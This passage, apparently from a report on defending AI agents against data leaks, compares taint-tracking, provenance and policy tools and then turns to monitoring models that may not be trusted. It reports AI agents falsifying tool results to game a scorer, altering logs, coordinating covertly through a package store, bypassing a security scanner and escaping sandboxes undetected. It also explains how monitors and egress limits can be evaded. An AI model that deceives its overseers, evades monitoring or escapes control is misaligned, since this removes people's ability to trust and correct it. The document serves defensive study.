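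As a precaution, two of the researchers reviewed all 400 scenario templates, and they set the answers before comparing the detectors. But each answer describes what a scenario was meant to do, and an agent may ignore the planted text. When the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the stronger model stopping some flows before they reached a sink. That is plausible, but the score doesn't distinguish those cases from flows the detector missed.

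The results for particular kinds of flow are more convincing. NeuroTaint found 37 of the 40 cases in which a source changed the agent's decision without appearing in the output, which a text filter can't detect. Most of its 13 misses overall involved repeated rewording or a long gap before the agent used the information.

NeuroTaint can also reduce how much a reviewer has to read. It flagged 203 of the 400 scenarios, of which 187 were real flows and 16 were false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 then judged whether each flagged action was unsafe, and it confirmed 179 of the real flows and dismissed all 16 false alarms. GPT-4.1 mini, used as the reviewer instead, confirmed only 126 of the real flows. The reviewer had instructions to treat the benchmark's test markers as sensitive content, which is more help than a reviewer of real email would get.

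The audit adds about a quarter of a second for each unit of the agent's work. It runs after the action, so it doesn't delay the agent, but the company learns of the leak in the Leeds reply only after the supplier does. Cai and colleagues also exclude images and hidden encodings in text, and they assume that the auditor has the model's intermediate reasoning as well as its tool calls.

### Flows from one session to another

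Many flows span several conversations. In one TaintBench scenario, an agent saves a confidential revenue forecast in a note, then retrieves the note three days later while drafting an operations report. Each session looks ordinary on its own.

The same could easily happen in Leeds. Suppose the assistant reads the closure memo in October and saves a note: "Leeds: no contracts beyond December." In November, a cleaning firm asks about renewing. The new conversation starts with a fresh running label, and the assistant finds its note and tells the firm there will be no renewal. FIDES would catch this if the storage kept the note's label, but ordinary memory software often stores only the text. On the 30 TaintBench scenarios that crossed sessions or agents, NeuroTaint found 28 flows and the FIDES baseline found 5, largely because NeuroTaint saved its labels and its graph between sessions.

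Saved labels raise the question of who can change them. In *Memlineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) propose storing each memory with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. Changing the memory's text or label invalidates the signature. A separate log, built to make tampering detectable, keeps a fingerprint of every signed entry. Deleting a memory adds a notice to the log but leaves the original fingerprint in place.

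A valid signature proves who wrote a note but not what the note was based on. Suppose a stranger's web page contains a false instruction, the assistant summarises the page, and the assistant signs the summary. The signature is genuine, and the stranger's text now looks like the assistant's own work. MemLineage therefore records each entry's parents, meaning the items that were in the conversation when the assistant wrote it, with a weight from 0 to 1 for how much each one contributed. A new entry c gets the worst label among its strong parents:

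$$t(c) = \max_{p\,:\,w(p,c) > \tau} t(p)$$

Here t ranges from 0 for trusted data to 3 for outside text, w(p,c) is the weight of parent p, and τ is a threshold that the operator chooses. Before a sensitive action such as a payment, the software checks the memories the action is based on and blocks it if any of them derives from outside text. The agent can still use those memories to answer questions.

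The simplest method gives every parent a weight of 1, which never loses an ancestor but brings back the cautious joining rule and its label creep. A judge model can instead give lower weights to parents that seem irrelevant, but the label may then fade over several summaries. Ouyang and Hou describe a judge whose weights start at 0.9 and shrink by 30% at each step, giving 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the outside label survives four rewritings and disappears at the fifth. A threshold that works for one summary in testing can therefore fail when that summary is summarized again.

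When no parent passes the threshold, the entry counts as trusted. A note whose real parent is missing from the record also counts as trusted, and an action based on it goes ahead. Operators can choose a stricter setting that refuses sensitive actions based on memories without parents, but this also blocks a reminder the user dictated herself, unless she confirms it again.

Ouyang and Hou tested three attacks on memory using a fixed script in place of a live model. All three succeeded without a defence, two against signatures alone, and none against the full MemLineage system. Because a script behaves the same way every time, this test confirms that the rules work as written but doesn't estimate how often they would fail in use. In a small trial with live models, GPT-5.3 Codex carried out the planted action in 5 of 20 runs without a defence and in none with MemLineage. With so few runs, seeing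 none is consistent with a true rate as high as 16%.

The signing and checking take less than a millisecond, so processing time is no obstacle. MemLineage's scope is a bigger limitation for the Leeds case, because it covers trust but not secrecy. The memo is a trusted document, so the October note would be trusted too, and the cleaning firm would receive the answer. The same list of parents could carry each document's permitted readers from one session to the next, but the experiments didn't test that.

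### Tracing an action back to the user's request

An agent can also go wrong by doing something that nobody asked for. She and colleagues built ProvenanceGuard for honest mistakes of this type, such as an agent that is told to request $30 from Daniel and pays him $30 instead. Before an action that changes something in the outside world, the software uses a language model to make three checks:

1. The tool has to suit the step that the agent is trying to complete.
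2. The arguments have to follow from the user's request or from earlier tool results. A payment of $1,700 would pass if the user had said that she owed two months' rent at $850.
3. The available information has to support only one action. If a user says "handle it" about a parking ticket, paying and disputing it might both be reasonable, so the agent should ask.

For the third check, the model doesn't see the agent's proposal, which prevents it from simply finding reasons to agree.

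The researchers compared ProvenanceGuard with a single prompt asking a model whether the action was misaligned, using 11 models as the judge. On 148 faulty runs, most of them involving vague requests, the single prompt missed 44.3% and ProvenanceGuard missed 2.1%. On 62 faulty runs from a benchmark of office tasks, the single prompt missed 32.4% and ProvenanceGuard missed 18.7%. ProvenanceGuard also interrupted fewer of the successful office runs (13.0% against 31.2%). It interrupted slightly more of the runs that two annotators had judged fully aligned (14.5% against 10.9%), but there were only 34 of those, too few to tell whether the difference is real.

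ProvenanceGuard would almost certainly approve the Leeds reply. The email tool suits the job, and the recipient's address comes from the supplier's message. The body of an email is exempt from the checks because She and colleagues expect an agent to compose it freely. Checking the body wouldn't help much, because ProvenanceGuard looks for evidence that supports an action, and the closure memo is strong evidence for not requesting a quote. ProvenanceGuard has no rule that some evidence is off limits for some recipients.

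### FORGE and the price of looser rules

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, which records an agent's messages, tool calls and results in a graph and checks the graph before each action. The operator writes the rules in Datalog, a logical language for querying databases. One rule in the paper blocks an email to an outsider if the email depends on both untrusted text and sensitive data. The rule follows chains of links of any length, so an email based on a summary of a sensitive file still counts as depending on that file.

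Under this rule, the Leeds reply stays in the outbox because the supplier's message is untrusted and the memo is sensitive. The printer email would stay there too if the assistant wrote it in the same conversation. FORGE links each message a model writes to everything in the model's context, so its graph is just as restrictive as a running label.

In their main comparison, Palumbo and colleagues wrote two policies for FORGE and ran both on AgentDojo, the office-work benchmark, with GPT-4o. The information-flow policy reproduces the trusted-action and permitted-readers rules from FIDES. The other, which they call a provenance policy, checks the individual arguments of each action. It lets the agent send an email after reading untrusted text, as long as the address comes from the user's request or another trusted source. For actions such as deletions, it also checks that the user asked for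 that kind of change and that the agent picked the right target.

The table's percentages are for agents that saw the user's request again after each batch of tool results. Repeating the request itself reduces attacks. The last column counts only attacks that achieved something, so it excludes attempts that FORGE blocked.

| Protection | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed during attacks | Attacks that took effect |
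|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7 | 72.5 | 14.1 |
| Tools limited to a list chosen in advance | 73.4 | 69.5 | 3.1 |
| Information-flow policy | 33.2 | 34.4 | 0.3 |
| Provenance policy | 62.5 | 63.8 | 0.2 |

The agent completed nearly twice as many tasks under the provenance policy, with about the same protection. FORGE didn't check the agent's final answer to its user, and all the remaining attacks in the last two rows concerned that answer, such as a recommendation of the attacker's hotel.

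The gap would probably be smaller against FIDES itself. Palumbo and colleagues applied the information-flow policy to AgentDojo's standard agent, without FIDES's hidden variables, which recovered about 8 percentage points for GPT-4o in the original tests. The gain might be a different size here because the set-ups differ.

AgentDojo is also as weak a test of secrecy here as it was for FIDES. The provenance policy is well suited to stopping attackers because they can seldom get an address into the user's request or the company's records. But if the supplier is in the company's contact list and the manager has asked for replies to her supplier emails, the policy allows the Leeds reply, which the permitted-readers check in the information-flow policy would have stopped. Part of the provenance policy's extra usefulness therefore comes from allowing the kind of email that reveals the closure.

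An operator could add a secrecy rule to FORGE. One of the paper's demonstrations does this for an assistant whose shared memory serves several people. Palumbo and colleagues split the assistant into four agents with separate memories. When a manager's agent asked whether an employee named Alex was free that week, the personal agent drafted an answer that mentioned doctor's appointments and stress over a failed pitch. A rule that uses a language model to look for reasons blocked the draft. On the second attempt, the agent saw only its rejected draft and the complaint, so it could remove details but not fetch new ones. The approved answer gave only the times. This is a worked example, not a measured test, and the researchers acknowledge that a cleverly worded answer could get past the language model.

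### What a record depends on

The guarantee from Palumbo and colleagues requires that every action that matters pass through the monitor and that the record include every event and link the rules refer to. If a program opens its own network connection outside the libraries FORGE monitors, the connection won't appear in the graph. If one step starts several tasks at once, FORGE may have to decide on an action before all their messages have reached the record. An unnecessary link leads to an unnecessary block, but a missing link is worse because the record looks complete but leads to the wrong conclusion. If the assistant read the closure memo through a tool that nobody had connected to the log, the investigation in Leeds would find only harmless documents.

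The record also needs protection from the people and programs it describes. An agent that can edit its own memory files could remove a note's history along with the note. MemLineage's signatures and log deal with later tampering, but only while the signing keys stay secret and the software that writes the entries is sound, since a false entry can still carry a valid signature. The record is also sensitive. A graph that links the closure memo to every email the assistant wrote afterwards would help anyone looking for the secret, so access to it needs to be at least as restricted as access to the memo.

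The hardest condition concerns what the model writes about its own work. If the assistant's reasoning includes "Leeds is closing, so I'll leave it out", NeuroTaint's judge has an easy job. If the reasoning says only "the supplier needs two quotes", the judge has to infer the memo's influence from the documents and the reply. ProvenanceGuard relies on the agent's stated plan to decide which step an action is meant to serve, and She and colleagues acknowledge that an action can fit a bad plan perfectly. (The benchmark runs contained no plans, so they had GPT-5 reconstruct them.)

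Models can leave things out of their reasoning without intending to mislead, and a model hiding a flow could give a false but plausible reason for each step. FORGE avoids both problems by recording only the model's inputs and outputs, not its explanations, which is why its graph links the printer email to the closure memo.

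## Monitoring when the model itself is not trusted

Most of the methods so far assume that the model is honest but careless, or that an outsider has tricked it. Research on AI control starts from the premise that safety measures should work even if the model acts against the people overseeing it. Developers can take this approach without believing that a particular model is hostile. They can't yet prove that it isn't, so they design for what it could do if it were.

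Distrusting the model is less far-fetched than it used to be. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the risk of "rogue deployments", in which agents run inside a company without its permission. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* says METR concluded that models now have the means, motive and opportunity to run small rogue deployments in pursuit of their own goals. David Rein, whom METR placed inside Anthropic to look for weaknesses, found several that a model could exploit, but he also found that models were very bad at some parts of the job.

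### Which assumptions survive

| Method | What it relies on | If the model works against its overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted-readers check | Correct labels, and no exit without a check | Still works, whatever wording the model chooses |
| Trusted-action check | Trusted inputs leading to a trustworthy decision | Fails, because the model may choose a harmful action unprompted |
| Hiding data before the model writes | Software outside the model | Still works, because the model never sees the secret |
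| Dropping labels after measuring influence | A model that uses its inputs in ordinary ways | Unreliable |
| Log of tool calls | Logging that the agent can't alter | Still works |
| Stated reasons, plans and sources | The model's honesty | Unreliable |
| Text filter | Wording that looks sensitive | Weak, because the model can write with the filter in mind |

An untrusted model undermines the trusted-action check most, because that check labels the model's output as trusted whenever the inputs are trusted. If the model may be an adversary, none of its output should be labeled trusted, but labeling all of it untrusted would block every payment and deletion the agent proposed.

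The either-policy rule for email already lets honest mistakes through. It would also let a hostile assistant send the memo to anyone, as long as the assistant had read only trusted text. A company that doesn't trust its model therefore needs the permitted-readers check at every exit. Even with that check, the model could still signal information through the timing and order of its actions.

The logs need protection as well. Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that overseers should treat an agent's transcripts, reasoning and outputs as untrusted input, and the systems that record and display them as security-critical. He adds that current models still seem fairly bad at hiding what they do, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence.

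The July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, shows why it matters where records are kept. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, examined about 1,300 transcripts. Greenblatt (2026) summarizes their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* and reports that more than 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had deliberately falsified. Agents also altered some logs within their reach, but the investigators found no successful change to the original records behind the transcripts.

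The falsified results were easy to spot, and the agents mostly wanted to fool an automatic scorer and rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. But a provenance graph built from those transcripts would still have contained false entries, and an agent trying to deceive people would presumably have made them harder to spot.

### Review by another model

A hostile agent may do harm without breaking any rule that a company has written down, so companies also use a second model to watch the first. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) notes that AI companies, governments and outside organisations already do this. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the reviewer typically reads the agent's actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them. (AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government research body.)

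One review is rarely enough because it raises too many false alarms. Suppose a company's agents take a million harmless actions a day and the reviewer wrongly flags 0.4% of them, the rate at which Anthropic's coding judge blocked ordinary actions. At five minutes each, checking the 4,000 false alarms would take over 40 people working eight-hour days. If a slower, more thorough model dismissed 95% of the false alarms first, people would have 200 to check.

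The second review also filters out some real cases. If each model catches 90% of them and their mistakes are unrelated, people see 81%. But the mistakes may well be related, especially if both reviewers are versions of the same model, and a hostile agent would look for cases that both miss.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers for monitoring the company's internal AI use. Layer 0 uses activation probes, small detectors that read the numbers inside a model as it runs. The next three layers are a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. Probes don't need the agent to explain itself honestly, but they must first learn to recognize the relevant signs.

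Reviewers also need to see more than one action at a time. OpenAI describes a model that bypassed a security scanner through steps that could each look acceptable on their own. The company paused internal use of the model and rebuilt its monitoring to judge whole sequences of actions, asking "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

A label has an advantage over a reviewer if the assistant spreads news of the Leeds closure over four harmless-looking emails. The reviewer would have to put the pieces together, but each email would carry the memo's restrictions in its label.

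AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well overseers can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found from AISI's latest tests that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

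凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the tests, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any working. The hardest would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the hardest that earlier models could solve this way. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. A reviewer that relies on reasoning text therefore has less information to use.

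AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it was following instructions, so the figure measures ability, not inclination. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

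### Auditing a sample

People can't read everything, but they can read a random sample. If auditors read a fraction f of an agent's outputs, and recognise a leak with probability d when they read one, their chance of catching at least one of k separate leaks is

$$1 - (1 - fd)^k$$

Suppose the auditors read 1% of outputs and recognise every leak they read. They have a 1% chance of catching a single leak, but a 63% chance of catching at least one of a hundred. If they recognise only half of the leaks they read, the 63% falls to 39%. An audit is therefore quite good at discovering that an agent leaks habitually, but very poor at catching the one email that gives away a closure.

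Labels can help auditors catch more leaks with the same effort. If only 2% of the assistant's emails carry a restriction from something it read, auditors who could read 1% of all emails could instead read half of the restricted ones. Their chance of reading any particular leak among those would rise from 1% to 50%. For this to work, the labels have to be right, and the assistant must not be able to predict which emails the auditors will read, since AISI found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them.

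### Approved destinations

Restricting where data can go doesn't require recognising the data. In the simplest version, software at the edge of the network checks each connection against a list of approved destinations and blocks connections to anywhere else. The model's arguments have no effect on this check, which works equally well whether the data is a huge file or a single word.

A list of approved destinations can't help when the wrong reader is at one of them, as in Leeds, where the supplier is an approved contact. An approved destination may also pass data on. In the July incident, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents used an internal store of software packages as a message board. More than 50 of them did so within hours of the first message, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The store was inside the company, so a list covering only outside addresses would not have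 caught these messages. The store was a sink that other agents could read, and its label should have listed those agents as readers.

The strictest list of allowed destinations is an empty one. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI's models in training now use a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. When a model looks something up in the stored copy, no request reaches an outside website, so the site's owner can't learn anything from which page the model chose. But the model also can't see today's news, place an order or send an email. OpenAI can accept these limits during training, but not for an office assistant.

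AISI faced a similar choice when testing agents' hacking skills. It had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and in a few runs they acted against real people outside the test. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes AISI's response, including tighter controls on internet access and real-time monitoring. AISI paused its riskiest tests until it had made these changes.

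An offline system still needs testing, because a list of destinations only controls the routes its designers know about. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had its strongest models attack the new barriers. The models found new ways to reach the internet and ways for supposedly separate tasks to communicate. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, brings these measures together. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI did not claim in that document that its isolated environments were impossible to breach.

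### Checking a web address before opening it

An agent that can browse the live web needs a finer check, because opening a page also sends information to the site's owner, who receives the full address requested, including any text after the site's name. If the assistant opened a page on the supplier's site with an address ending in "sites=derby,hull", the supplier could learn as much from its own records as from the email. Approving the site wouldn't prevent this, since the supplier runs it.

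One solution is to let the agent open only addresses that were already public:

1. The software holds the request before anything leaves.
2. It looks up the complete address in an index of the web, built by a program with no access to the user's data or conversations.
3. If the address is in the index, the software opens the page. Otherwise it blocks the request, or shows the user the full address and asks.

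An address that was in the index before the assistant read the memo can't have been written using the memo. The software therefore doesn't need to identify the secret or decode it. This makes the software more robust against a dishonest model than the ChatGPT defence that searches outgoing data for information from the conversation, because that defence has to recognise the information.

The software has to match the whole address, because if it matched only the site's name, the agent could send any text after it. It has to repeat the check if the page redirects the agent. The index also has to be on a system the company trusts, because looking up an address reveals it to whoever runs the index.

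The agent can still leak some information through its choice of which public page to open. By the same counting as for acceptable wordings, one visit to a site with 1,024 indexed pages can reveal up to 10 bits to the site's owner. A limit of three visits would keep the total to about 30 bits, but one bit is enough to reveal the Leeds decision, so the permitted-readers check still has to apply to an agent that has read the memo.

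The check also gets in the way of ordinary work. Many useful addresses are private or new, such as those of a shared document, an order page or a quote form with its own code. None of these would be in a public index, so the manager would have to approve them, and approval prompts tire people out. A company could exempt its own document store to reduce prompts, but only if outsiders can't read that store's records.

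### Limits on volume

A volume cap limits how much data can leave in a given time, wherever it goes. Caps are especially useful to companies that develop AI, because their most valuable secret, their models' weights, is very large. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and 500 billion of them, stored at two bytes each, take up a terabyte.

If S is the size of a secret in bytes and r is the cap in bytes per second, the time needed to copy it out is

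$$t = \frac{S}{r}$$

| What leaves | Size | At 1 megabyte a second | At 100 megabytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 11.6 days | 2.8 hours |
| Customer database | 1 gigabyte | 17 minutes | 10 seconds |
| The Leeds reply | 107 bytes | 0.1 milliseconds | 0.001 milliseconds |
| A 128-bit key | 16 bytes | 0.016 milliseconds | 0.00016 milliseconds |

A cap of 1 megabyte a second gives the company more than a week to notice that someone is copying the weights, but it doesn't usefully protect the key, and neither would a lower cap. An assistant limited to a megabyte a day would need about 2,700 years to send the weights but could still send 62,500 keys every day.

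The cap has to cover all the exits together. If each of the 1,200 agents in the July incident had been allowed 1 megabyte a second, together they could have sent a terabyte in about 14 minutes. A thief could still copy the weights slowly under a speed limit, so a company also needs to limit the total sent over weeks. A compressed copy of the weights would take proportionately less time than the table shows.

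A tight cap can also conflict with legitimate work. A company that sends customers 1,000 replies a second, averaging 2,000 bytes each, sends 2 megabytes a second, which is twice the cap. It would have to put the tight cap on the machines that store the weights and send customers' replies by a separate route with its own limit.

The replies could still carry a little hidden data. If each reply contained 20 sentences and each sentence could hide 4 bits, a thief who could collect every reply would need about three years to receive a terabyte, but could receive the key in two replies.

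According to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, OpenAI restricts traffic leaving the systems that hold its unreleased weights, uses private network links, and requires several people to approve access. These measures should be as useful against a human thief as against a model trying to copy itself out, because both have to move the same terabyte of weights through the same exits.

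### Stopping a transfer

A volume cap only gives the company time to react, so its value depends on how fast the company does so. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training sandbox reached the internet through a gap in the network filtering and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

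About 2 hours and 42 minutes passed between the first query and the end of the run. If the agent had been copying a terabyte of weights at 1 megabyte a second, it would have sent 9.7 gigabytes by then, or about 1%. At 100 megabytes a second, it would have sent 97%. The monitor worked in this incident, but with a loose cap on transfer speed, nearly all the weights would have been copied out before anyone acted on the alert.

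OpenAI has since shortened the last step. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system itself fails, which is safer than letting output continue. EconoTimes reports that work now also pauses automatically when a research model reaches the internet.

The 35 seconds start from the decision, so they don't include the time taken to notice the problem. If an alert again took 12 minutes and an automatic halt followed, an agent sending 1 megabyte a second would get out about 755 megabytes, less than a thousandth of the weights. That is still enough to send a 16-byte key millions of times. To protect a secret that small, the company has to check the first message before it leaves.
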